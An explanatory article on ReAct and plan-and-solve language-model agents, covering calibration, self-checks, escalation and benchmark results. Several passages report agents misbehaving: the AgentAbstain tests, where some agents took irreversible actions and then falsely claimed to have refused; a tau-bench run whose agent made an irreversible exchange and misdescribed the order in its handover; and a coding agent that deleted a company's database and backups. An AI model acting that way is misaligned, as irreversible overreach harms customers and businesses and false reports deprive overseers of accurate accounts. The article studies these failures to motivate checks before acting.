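# ReAct and Plan-and-Solve Agents: Self-Checks and Escalation When Confidence Is Low

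## What an agent loop is, and what low confidence and escalation mean

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop until a task ends. The model itself only reads text and writes a continuation. Software around the model turns some of that output into actions, such as looking up a record or issuing a refund, and feeds the result back to the model.

Two common designs for the loop are ReAct and plan-and-solve. A ReAct agent (the name joins "reasoning" and "acting") chooses one step at a time based on the last result, while a plan-and-solve agent writes a plan first and then carries it out. Either can go wrong without any outward sign, so researchers are interested in agents that estimate how likely their next step is to be right. When the estimate is low, the agent can, for example, escalate instead of continuing. Escalation, which papers also call deferral, means passing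 the decision to a person or a stronger model.

### A refund, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated online shop with 500 customers, 1,000 orders and a written policy. In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both. She wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to be told both amounts, which are $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange.

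The agent starts from a prompt, which is the text that its designers and the customer supply. Here it contains the shop's policy, a description of each tool, and Davis's opening message. A tool is a function that the model can call by writing the function's name and the details it needs. The shop has fifteen tools, and seven of them change the database.

Suppose the agent first looks up Davis by name and postcode. The lookup is an action, and the customer number it returns is an observation. The agent fetches her order in the same way. The model might then write that the order has arrived, so a return or an exchange is possible but not both, and that the next step is to work out the two savings. This text is a thought, which the model writes for itself and which changes nothing in the shop. The agent then looks up the prices of pet beds and office chairs, gives Davis the two figures, gets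 her agreement and calls the return tool. Messages to the customer count as actions here, and her replies as observations. The trajectory is the whole sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt.

At each step the model receives its context, which is the prompt plus the trajectory so far. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) represents the context at step t as c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), where o is an observation and a is an action. A thought adds text to the context but no new observation. Unless the designers add a separate memory, the context is the model's only information about the case, so a mistake in it remains in the input to every later step.

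The loop also needs a stopping condition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes a loop that runs until the model calls a tool reserved for the final output, or replies without calling any tool. Loops also commonly end when an error occurs or the agent reaches a maximum number of turns. In the simulated shop, the limit is 30 actions.

### Prompts that draw out reasoning

Many of the early experiments used models that had to be prompted to reason, and the terms for those prompts are still in use. A few-shot prompt contains a few worked examples of the task, while a zero-shot prompt contains instructions but no examples.

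*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which includes intermediate reasoning in the prompt's examples so that the model writes out its own steps before answering. In one problem from the paper, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answers 27 when the example in its prompt gives only the final answer, but it writes out its steps and gets the correct answer, 9, when the example includes the reasoning.

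Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" to a zero-shot prompt raised the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic problems. Developers now train models, often called thinking models, to reason at length before they answer.

Self-consistency means sampling several answers to one question, each with its own chain of thought, and taking the most common. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 samples per question from Google's PaLM-540B and raised its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They suspected that sound chains of thought tend to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones do. If so, the share of samples that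 agree also gives some idea of how far to trust the answer. But the method needs answers that can be counted, so it suits arithmetic much better than a long conversation with a customer.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that an answer, a step or a whole task is right. Even a single fixed task has a probability of success, because the same agent can act differently on each attempt. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao, Shinn and colleagues tested in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single attempt. Its chance of solving the same task eight times out of eight was under 25%.

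An agent's confidence might come from the model's own statement, from the agreement among several samples, or from some other signal. Wherever it comes from, the figure has to match results, and that match is calibration. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the usual definition. Let Y be 1 if the output is correct and 0 if not, and let c be the reported confidence. The agent is calibrated if

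Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every value p that it reports.

Suppose a refund agent reports 80% confidence in each of 100 decisions. It is calibrated at that level if 80 turn out right, but suppose only 60 do, which makes it overconfident by 20 points. It also reports 60% confidence in each of another 100 decisions, and 55 turn out right, a gap of 5 points. The average gap, weighted by the number of decisions in each group, is 12.5 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error, and a perfect score is zero.

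An agent that handles 70% of cases correctly and reports 70% confidence for every one gets a perfect calibration score. As Lin and colleagues point out about constant predictions of this kind, that confidence figure doesn't help find the bad cases. The shop also needs confidence to be high for refunds that will turn out right and low for the others. A threshold, the confidence below which the agent checks, asks or escalates, is useful only then. The right threshold depends on the cost of mistakes and the cost of a person's time.

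### Four responses to doubt

A self-check is any step in which an agent examines its own output or progress before going on. If the agent is unsure about Davis's return, for example, it could fetch the order again, confirm that the status is "delivered" and redo the subtraction behind the $41.64 before calling the return tool. A self-check doesn't disturb anyone or change the database, but it helps only if the agent can notice what it missed the first time.

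The agent can ask the user for missing information without handing off the task, which is called clarification. Under the shop's policy, a refund goes either to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has, and only Davis can choose between them. The policy also requires the agent to list the details of any database change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. This is a request for permission, which the agent must make however sure it is.

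The agent can escalate by using one of the shop's tools to transfer the customer to a human agent with a short written summary. The shop's policy allows this only for requests that the agent cannot handle with its own actions. OpenAI's guide recommends escalation in more cases, both when the agent has failed too many times and before sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds. Under this guidance, a large refund would go to a person even if the agent were 99% confident, at least until the agent has a record that justifies trusting it.

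The agent can also abstain, which means declining the request or saying that the task cannot be done. If Davis wanted her money on a friend's card, the agent should decline. τ-bench also includes an airline whose customers may correct the passengers' details on a booking but not change the number of passengers. Under the airline's policy, even a human agent can't change the number, so transferring the customer would only make them wait longer for the same refusal.

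The right response depends on the source of the doubt at least as much as on its strength. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user, but if a fact is missing, it should look the fact up or hand the task over. Lin and colleagues observe that a single score cannot by itself distinguish these cases. An agent that is "60% sure" about Davis's refund may not know which payment method she prefers, or it may not know the policy. Asking her would only tell it the payment method.

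Abstention is hard to test because an agent that refused everything would look very safe. *AgentAbstain* (2026) therefore pairs each fully specified task with a version containing exactly one thing that makes going ahead wrong, harmful or unjustified. An agent has to act on the first and abstain on the second. Sometimes the obstacle appears only after several tool calls. Some agents in these tests took irreversible actions and then claimed to have refused.

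### Why a mistake costs more in a loop

According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an agent that acts on a misread returns policy changes a record, while a chatbot that makes the same mistake only produces a wrong sentence that somebody can correct. An agent's errors can also build up. If it assumes something at step two without verifying it, later steps rely on that assumption, until the agent is working from many inferences that nobody has checked against the facts.

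If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the agent never repairs a mistake, then all t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. A ten-step refund therefore comes out right about 60% of the time when each step is 95% reliable, and about 90% of the time when each is 99% reliable. The chance of success drops to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is roughly 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) work through this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and find it encouraging, because a small gain in accuracy per step lets an agent complete a much longer task.

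Real agents break both assumptions. First, their errors aren't independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and had them keep a running total as new words came in, one per turn, with no room to reason. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. The more they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and larger models were no less affected. Thinking models were not affected by earlier mistakes, so the problem applies mainly to agents that use a non-thinking model for routine steps.

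An agent can repair some of its mistakes. It can try again after an error message or search again after a failed search. Other mistakes can't be repaired by any later step, so the agent has to catch them before it acts.

One GPT-4o run in τ-bench shows how easily an agent can miss a cue to check before acting. Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order, and opens by saying he has "a couple of exchanges" to make. The exchange tool works only once per order, and the policy tells the agent to collect all the items before calling it. The agent lists the details of the keyboard exchange, gets a "yes" and calls the tool. Rossi then brings up the thermostat. The agent gets a "yes" for that too, but the second call returns an error because the order's status has changed from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The agent transfers him to a human only after this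 error, and wrongly writes in its summary that the order is still marked as delivered.

The agent asked Rossi and later escalated, but neither helped. Rossi's "yes" was no safeguard because he couldn't have known about the once-only rule. The agent handed over to a human only after it had taken an irreversible step, and it described the problem falsely. A self-check against the policy before the first exchange would have been useful. Yao, Shinn and colleagues reviewed 36 failed runs by hand. About a quarter involved wrong decisions of this sort, and in more than half the agent had filled in a wrong detail or given the customer wrong or incomplete information.

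Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, said that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its backups on April 24, 2026, with a single call to its cloud provider. He said some rental firms could not find records for people who had arrived to pick up their cars. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026), the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the deletion took nine seconds. Nobody can step in that quickly, so any check has to come before the call. OpenAI's guide suggests rating every tool as low, medium or high risk, according to whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. The software can then pause before using a risky tool so that a check can run or a person can review the action.

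### The recurring test environments

Besides the simulated shop and airline, experiments on agents often use a few other test environments. HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require combining two or more Wikipedia passages. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does household chores by typing commands, such as finding a pepper shaker and putting it where it belongs. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, all screened by human reviewers. For each report, the agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass.

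These environments differ in how much harm a wrong step does. A bad Wikipedia search wastes a step. In ALFWorld the agent can usually put the wrong object back, and on SWE-bench Verified it can rewrite its code any number of times before submitting it. But Rossi's agent had only one exchange to make. Good results on HotpotQA are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent will stop before an action like that.

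## ReAct: alternating reasoning with actions

Before ReAct, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. A model with a chain-of-thought prompt could reason but couldn't look anything up, while most early agents chose actions without first writing out their reasoning. In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues joined the two by treating a thought as one more kind of action.

### Thoughts as actions

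Let A be the set of actions that the environment accepts, such as a search or a return. The agent picks from A according to a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives the probability of each action given the context so far. ReAct enlarges the set to Â = A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. When the agent picks an action from A, the environment returns an observation, and the action and observation are added to the context. When it picks a piece of text from L, called a thought and written â_t, the environment does not change and the context becomes c_{t+1} = (c_t, â_t).

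A thought helps because the right action can be hard to infer directly from the context. In Mei Davis's case, the agent has to work out two savings, compare them and choose the return. The choice is easy once the model has written down both figures. Thoughts can also break a goal into parts, pick out the useful fact from a long observation, or supply common sense, such as where people usually keep knives.

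Since L is unlimited, an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts are worth writing, so it needs a model that already produces sensible text. Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM-540B without further training and put a few worked examples in the prompt. People wrote these examples by solving sample tasks and typing their thoughts alongside their actions. The prompt included six examples for HotpotQA and three for Fever, a set of claims that the agent must label as supported, refuted or impossible to settle from Wikipedia. Adding more examples didn't help.

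In these examples, thoughts and actions strictly alternate. For household chores and shopping, which can take dozens of actions, the examples contain only occasional thoughts, and the model determines when to write one.

### A HotpotQA question, step by step

The agent has three actions for questions like these. Search returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with a given title, or suggests five similar titles if there is no such page. Lookup returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, like the "find" command in a browser. Finish submits an answer and ends the task. Much better search tools existed in 2022, but Yao and colleagues wanted the model to reason about what to look for.

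In one of the six HotpotQA examples, the task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (a period of mountain building) extends into. The trajectory is below, with the thoughts and observations paraphrased.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area, then the area's elevation | search[Colorado orogeny] | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
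| 2 | There is nothing here about the eastern sector | lookup[eastern sector] | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | The High Plains are the area, so their elevation comes next | search[High Plains] | The name covers two distinct regions |
| 4 | The search should be for the region in the United States | search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
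| 5 | That range is the answer | finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | The task ends |

The search in step 3 runs into a small problem because the name is ambiguous, and the model corrects it in the next thought. Yao and colleagues also made an "Act" prompt by deleting the thoughts from the same trajectories and keeping the actions and observations. Comparing the two prompts shows what the thoughts contribute.

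### Results and failures

The scores below are for PaLM-540B, a 2022 model with no special training in using tools. A HotpotQA answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

| Method | HotpotQA (%) | Fever (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act (no thoughts) | 25.7 | 58.9 |
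| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Self-consistency, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |

ReAct beat Act by about two points on both HotpotQA and Fever. It also beat chain of thought on Fever, where a true claim and a false one may differ by a single detail that the model has to look up. But on HotpotQA it lost to chain of thought, and even to answering directly without reasoning or searching. None of the prompts came close to systems trained specifically for these tasks, which scored 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on Fever.

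Yao and colleagues read 200 HotpotQA trajectories from ReAct and chain of thought, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong answers from each method. Hallucination (made-up facts or reasoning) accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of chain of thought's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering.

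These percentages are shares of failures. Both methods failed on roughly 70% of questions, so if the samples are typical, chain of thought failed through hallucination on about 40 questions in every 100, and ReAct failed through faulty reasoning on about 34. ReAct largely replaced hallucination with reasoning errors. In a further 29% of ReAct's failures, the answer was arguably right but didn't match the reference. For example, the model gave a man's nationality as "Israeli" and the reference had "Israel-American".

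In one kind of reasoning error specific to ReAct, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because they always took the model's most likely next word. Such loops are easy to catch, since ordinary software can detect when an agent has made the same call three times.

Errors are harder to catch when a trajectory ends normally. In one example, the ReAct agent was asked which board game came out first, San Marco or About Time. Its search for San Marco returned a district of Venice, and its search for About Time found no page. It then wrote that About Time is a 2013 film and answered San Marco, which happened to be correct. Of ReAct's correct answers, 6% relied on made-up facts or reasoning like this, compared with 14% for chain of thought.

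### Switching method on low confidence

Yao and colleagues combined ReAct with chain of thought because ReAct relies on information the model retrieves, while chain of thought relies on the model's internal knowledge. Each of their two back-off rules switches to the other method when the current one seems to be failing.

One rule starts with self-consistency, in which the model writes 21 separate chains of thought and takes the most common answer. If that answer gets fewer than half the votes, the system runs ReAct instead, because scattered answers suggest the model doesn't know the facts. The rule raised self-consistency's score from 60.4% to 64.6% on Fever, but only from 33.4% to 34.2% on HotpotQA.

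The other rule starts with ReAct and falls back on the vote if the agent has no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever. Yao and colleagues chose those limits because more steps didn't improve ReAct's results. The fallback raised ReAct's score from 27.4% to 35.1% on HotpotQA and from 60.9% to 62.0% on Fever.

On HotpotQA, a ReAct run that ends without an answer scores zero, so replacing it with a vote can't lower the score. This helps explain the large gain of 7.7 points, which comes from questions on which ReAct ran out of steps and the vote was right. The vote-first rule is riskier because the answer it discards may be correct even with only nine votes, so its gain is net of those losses.

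Of the two triggers, only the vote share gives a rough estimate of whether an answer is right. A share of one half doesn't necessarily mean a 50% chance, and the estimate fails when the samples agree on the same false belief. The step limit only detects that the agent hasn't finished, so it would have missed the San Marco answer, because that agent stopped within the limit.

With only three to five samples, the combined methods could also match what self-consistency achieved with 21. The same model does all the work in both cases, so switching methods is not escalation. ReDAct, a later version of the loop, escalates doubtful steps to a stronger model.

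### Chores and shopping

ReAct's advantage was larger in tasks with many actions. On 134 ALFWorld games, Yao and colleagues tried six prompts for each type of chore, using different pairs of worked examples. The best ReAct prompt solved 71% of the games and the best Act prompt 45%. BUTLER, an earlier agent trained on about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of chore, solved 37%. ReAct's six prompts averaged 57%, which is a fairer measure than the best score. The worst scored 48%, so the choice of examples alone could move the result by 23 points.

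In one game, the agent must put a clean knife on a countertop. The Act agent picked up a knife, went back to a countertop and tried to clean it there instead of at the sink. The game returned "Nothing happens", and the agent repeated the same few commands from then on. After picking up the knife, the ReAct agent wrote that it now had to go to the sink and clean it, and it did so.

Yao and colleagues also tested a less effective kind of thought, which only restated the current situation and what remained to be done, in imitation of an earlier robotics system called Inner Monologue. The best prompt of this kind solved 53% of the games. In the knife game, the agent kept writing that it needed to find "a clean knife". It took a dirty one, put it on the countertop without cleaning it, and then kept trying to put it there again. The wording of the thought may have led the model to treat the knife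 as already clean.

WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million products, where an agent must buy a product that matches a written request. ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of 500 requests, Act on 30.1%, and expert humans on 59.6%. When asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips under $50, the Act agent opened the first result, an $85 box of strawberry banana crisps, and bought it. The ReAct agent compared three results in a thought and chose a $12.99 product with the right flavor.

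Just before buying in that successful run, the model wrote that the "pack of 6" option seemed good, then clicked the pack of 16. The action was right even though the thought was wrong, so the thought can't fully explain the action.

### Did the examples do the work?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) center their critique on that gap between thoughts and actions in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. They argued that ReAct succeeded mainly because the examples in the prompt closely resembled the task, and that the reasoning contributed little. In the ALFWorld experiments, an agent that had to heat something always got two examples of heating something.

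Verma and colleagues kept the ALFWorld setup and changed only the examples. They ran the two GPT-3.5 models on all 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60. The table gives the percentage of games solved.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
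| Placebo thoughts | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One example of a different chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples of a different chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

The placebo was a stock phrase telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. In another variation, the examples showed two failed actions instead of what to do next, and all three GPT models did better than with the original prompt. If the content of the thoughts guided the agent, replacing good advice with useless text should have hurt every model badly.

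The most damaging result is in the last row of the table, where examples of the wrong chore left every model close to zero, even though all six types of chore take place in the same house with mostly the same commands. GPT-3.5 Instruct solved 52% of the games that involved putting one object somewhere, but with examples from those games, it solved only 9% of the games that involved putting two objects there. Its thoughts were also a poor guide to what it could do, since it chose an invalid action 40% of the time after writing one.

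The original experiments never used examples from a different type of chore, so they don't test the point about similarity. Still, similarity doesn't explain why ReAct beat Act, because both prompts contained the same examples of the same chores and only the thoughts differed. The weakness also isn't specific to ReAct. When Verma and colleagues put all the thoughts at the start, examples of the wrong chore cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 46.6% to 10.4%. The models of the time generalized badly from a few examples, with or without interleaved thoughts.

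The evidence that thoughts don't matter is more mixed. The strongest model in the table, Claude 3 Opus, won 34 of its 60 games with the original prompt, 30 with the thoughts at the start and 18 with the placebo. The drop of four games could easily be chance, but the drop of 16 is hard to dismiss. So the content of the thoughts did seem to matter for the one model that handled the original prompt fairly well. The GPT models did poorly even with the original prompt (GPT-4's 23.3% was less than half of PaLM's average), so it is difficult to tell whether the thoughts were useless or the format didn't suit those models.

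Putting all the thoughts first is also possible only in certain environments. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) acknowledged in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, a later version of the critique, that it works in ALFWorld because the house doesn't change by itself. They extended the tests to WebShop and to newer models, including GPT-4o, and reached the same overall conclusion. But an agent serving Yusuf Rossi couldn't have written its thoughts about the thermostat in advance, because he hadn't mentioned the thermostat yet. How ReAct compares with agents that plan first is a separate question that requires testing both on the same tasks.

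A more recent experiment puts the value of thoughts somewhere in between. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a group of agents that solve visual puzzles by inferring a rule from a few examples. Removing one agent's space for writing thoughts lowered the share of puzzles solved within two tries from 57.50% to 51.75%, a drop too large to be explained by chance, and cut the cost by 32%. Chain of thought alone solved only 30.00%. Most of the system's gain over that baseline came from dividing up the work and running code to check candidate rules. The experiment doesn't show whether the thoughts helped because of their content or because they gave the model more room to compute.

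### The loop without a special prompt

Developers no longer need to teach a model to alternate reasoning with actions by putting worked examples in the prompt. *ReAct* contained an early sign of this. Of the four methods Yao and colleagues compared on HotpotQA, ReAct was the worst when they prompted smaller versions of PaLM, but the best when they trained those models on 3,000 successful trajectories. The trained 62-billion-parameter model also beat the 540-billion-parameter model, whichever of the four methods they used to prompt it.

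Current models are trained to use tools. According to OpenAI's guide to function calling, the developer describes each tool and the inputs it needs in a structured format. The model replies with a call in that format. The cycle of action and observation runs as before, but the program no longer has to pick search commands out of ordinary text.

ReAct's practice of putting thoughts between actions took a little longer to be adopted. Some of the first thinking models reasoned before they began to respond but not between tool calls. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which only gives the model somewhere to write. This is almost literally ReAct's enlarged action space. In τ-bench's online shop, the tool raised the share of tasks solved on a single attempt from 78.3% to 81.2%. For the airline, which has a more complicated policy, the share rose from 37.0% to 57.0% when the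 prompt also contained examples of how to reason about customers' requests, and the tool alone helped less. That fits the critique fairly well, since much of the gain still depended on examples close to the task.

Anthropic later added a note to the same page recommending the model's built-in thinking over the tool in most cases. *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, from Anthropic's 2026 documentation, shows how built-in thinking works between calls. A user asks for the revenue from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with the monthly average. Claude thinks, calls a calculator and gets 7,500. It thinks again, queries a database and gets 5,200, then thinks a third time and answers that the revenue is 44% above average. Without thinking between calls, Claude would do all its reasoning before the calculator ran. It would give the same answer here, but if the calculator returned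 a surprising result, it would not reason about it in writing before the next call.

Developers call this interleaved thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, it happens automatically, and developers can make it more or less frequent with an "effort" setting. Claude may skip it on simple requests, much as ReAct's household agent wrote a thought only occasionally. On models that let developers force a tool call, forcing one makes the response begin with the call and skip the thinking, so the model can't use that thinking to check a risky step first.

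OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* warned in 2025 that asking those models to plan more before each call, an old prompting habit, might make them perform worse. It recommended spelling out the order of the calls instead. For a refund, the agent should confirm delivery, check the policy, create the refund and only then notify the customer. An instruction like that would probably have helped Rossi's agent. The guide also suggested telling the model to ask for clarification when it is unsure of the details for a call, which is a small step toward acting on low confidence.

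### Keeping the thoughts

In ReAct, every thought stays in the context. A model with built-in thinking keeps its earlier reasoning in the context only if the developer's software sends it back with each tool result. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* reports that this improves performance on SWE-bench by about 3%. MiniMax (2025), a Chinese AI company, measured much larger effects in some environments for its M2 model.

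| Test | Earlier thoughts kept | Earlier thoughts dropped |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (code repair) | 69.4 | 67.2 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 44.0 | 31.4 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 |
| xBench (agent tasks) | 72.0 | 66.0 |

The effect on code repair is small, perhaps because the files already record what the agent has done. In a customer service conversation or a long search, the agent's conclusions may exist only in its thoughts. MiniMax's later technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), says the gains were largest in deep search and software engineering, which fits the BrowseComp figures better than the SWE-bench ones. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to think between tool calls, also found that keeping the thoughts helped on all seven of its benchmarks.

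These results support sending a model's earlier reasoning back to it more strongly than they support the value of thoughts in general. A model that learned to work with its earlier reasoning in view may do badly without it because the input is unfamiliar, just as GPT-3.5 did badly with unfamiliar examples.

Models also differ in how long they keep their thoughts. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini kept their reasoning between tool calls but discarded it when the user sent the next message. Suppose such an agent noted a doubt about the once-only exchange rule in its reasoning, then asked Rossi to confirm the keyboard. When he said "yes", the note would be gone unless the agent had also included it in its message to him.

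ReAct lets people read an agent's thoughts and correct its course by editing them, which Yao and colleagues considered an advantage. Built-in thinking makes this harder. OpenAI shows only summaries of its models' reasoning and can pass the full text back in encrypted form, while Anthropic requires developers to return Claude's thinking unmodified. A person who spots a mistake in a summary can still send the agent a message or block its next call, but can't edit the underlying thought.

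## Plan-and-Solve: planning first, then carrying out the plan

The name "plan-and-solve" comes from a single prompt for word problems. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) replaced "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to write a plan and then carry it out. (They are a different group from the one behind self-consistency.) Their model had no tools and received no observations, so it could not discover that a step had failed.

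Later planner-executor agents do use tools, with one model call writing the plan and other calls carrying it out. Their designers had to work out how to plan around results that don't exist yet and when to change the plan, problems that don't arise with the Plan-and-Solve prompt.

### The prompt

Wang and colleagues first tested GPT-3 on 100 GSM8K problems using the older prompt, "Let's think step by step". It got 46 wrong. Seven of these errors came from calculation mistakes, 12 from a missing step, and 27 from misunderstanding the problem or reasoning incoherently. Listing the subtasks before starting should help mainly with the missing steps.

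The basic prompt, PS, begins "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem", then tells the model to carry out the plan step by step. A longer version, PS+, also tells it to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals", to calculate intermediate results, and to pay attention to calculation and common sense.

In one problem, Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the question is how much they weigh together. With PS+, the model lists the variables, finds that Alex weighs 4 × 125 − 2 = 498 pounds, and adds 125 + 498 to get 623. A model that left out the addition might answer 498.

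The model's text now contains several numbers, so a second call picks out the answer. Its prompt consists of the problem, the reasoning from the first call, and the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence with 623.

### Results on GPT-3 and on newer models

The table gives the percentage of problems that text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, answered correctly.

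| Prompt | Average of six arithmetic sets | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 70.4 | 56.4 |
| PS | 72.9 | 58.2 |
| PS+ | 76.7 | 59.3 |
| Chain of thought with hand-written examples | 77.6 | 58.4 |

On average, PS+ scored within a point of prompts with hand-written examples, without using any. The plan seems to be an essential part of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues told the model to extract the variables and then solve the problem, without mentioning a plan, it scored 50.5% on GSM8K, about six points below "Let's think step by step". Adding an instruction to calculate intermediate values raised the score to 54.8%, still below that baseline.

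They sorted the errors on the same 100 problems again. Missing-step errors fell from 12 to 10 with PS and to 7 with PS+, but misunderstandings hardly changed, at 26 with PS and 27 with PS+. A model that misreads a problem will plan for the wrong problem, and an agent that misreads a customer's request can do the same.

Part of PS+'s lead may come from trying several wordings. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions, PS scored 42.5%, and three versions of PS+ that differ by only a few words scored 42.9%, 43.7% and 46.0%. The main results use the 46.0% score. Voting made a much bigger difference than planning. On GSM8K, self-consistency with ten samples per problem raised PS+ from 58.7% to 73.7%, and zero-shot chain of thought with the same voting reached 70.7%.

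The prompt makes almost no difference on newer models. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf et al., 2025) used a version of PS+ as a baseline for Qwen3, a family of thinking models. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 99.4% with or without it. On GSM-Hard, which puts awkward numbers into GSM8K problems, its score rose from 71.9% to 72.9%, and the scores of the other three sizes also changed by about a point or less. A problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right, so the scoring could hide a small effect on single attempts. The most likely explanation is that thinking models break a problem into parts without being told to.

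Splitting the work between calls had a clearer effect. When Struppek and colleagues had one call extract the facts and gave the next call only that list, the Qwen3 models wrote between a third and a half as many tokens on word problems, usually with similar accuracy. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that models read and write, and providers charge by the token.)

### Planning around missing results

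A ReAct agent rereads its whole context at every step, which uses a lot of tokens. *ReWOO*, short for "reasoning without observation" (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), avoids this by having the model write the complete plan before any tool runs. A Planner writes the steps, a Worker runs the tools, and a Solver uses the plan and the results to produce the answer.

Each result has a label, which later steps can use before the result exists. For the question about the Colorado orogeny from ReAct's examples, a plan might look like this:

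1. #E1: search Wikipedia for "Colorado orogeny".
2. #E2: ask a language model which area the eastern sector extends into, given #E1.
3. #E3: search Wikipedia for #E2.
4. #E4: ask a language model for the elevation range, given #E3.

The software replaces each label with the real result when it arrives.

The saving in tokens grows with the number of steps. Suppose the prompt has P tokens and each step adds s more. A ReAct run of k steps reads kP + s·k(k−1)/2 tokens, because every call includes everything before it. ReWOO reads the prompt at most twice, once for the Planner and once for the Solver, and each step once, so it reads at most 2P + ks tokens (not counting tools that are themselves models). With a prompt of 1,500 tokens and five steps of 200 tokens each, ReAct reads 9,500 tokens and ReWOO reads at most 4,000.

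In tests with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, ReWOO used 1,986 tokens per question and ReAct used 9,795. ReWOO also answered slightly more questions correctly, 42.4% against 40.8%. But chain of thought without any tools got 41.6%, so these results are better evidence about token use than about accuracy.

Xu and colleagues read 100 failures from each method. Bad reasoning appeared in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct also exceeded its context limit 18 times, while ReWOO never did. ReWOO's failures more often involved searches that didn't return what it needed (29 against 20) and wrong conclusions drawn from good evidence (11 against 3). A typical bad plan looked up a person on Wikipedia and relied on the result to include their age.

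The Colorado plan depends on the same kind of assumption. In ReAct's trajectory, the first search returned nothing about the eastern sector, so step 2 would have lacked the information it needed.

Xu and colleagues also made every tool reply "No evidence found." ReAct's accuracy fell to zero and ReWOO's to 13.2%, which they count as a sign of ReWOO's robustness. But without evidence, ReWOO could only answer from memory, and it was wrong about seven times in eight. A refund agent whose tools return no evidence ought to stop instead of answering from memory.

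Some tasks can't be planned this way. If an ALFWorld agent has to put a vase in a safe but doesn't know where the vase is, its plan would have to cover every drawer, shelf and cabinet in the room.

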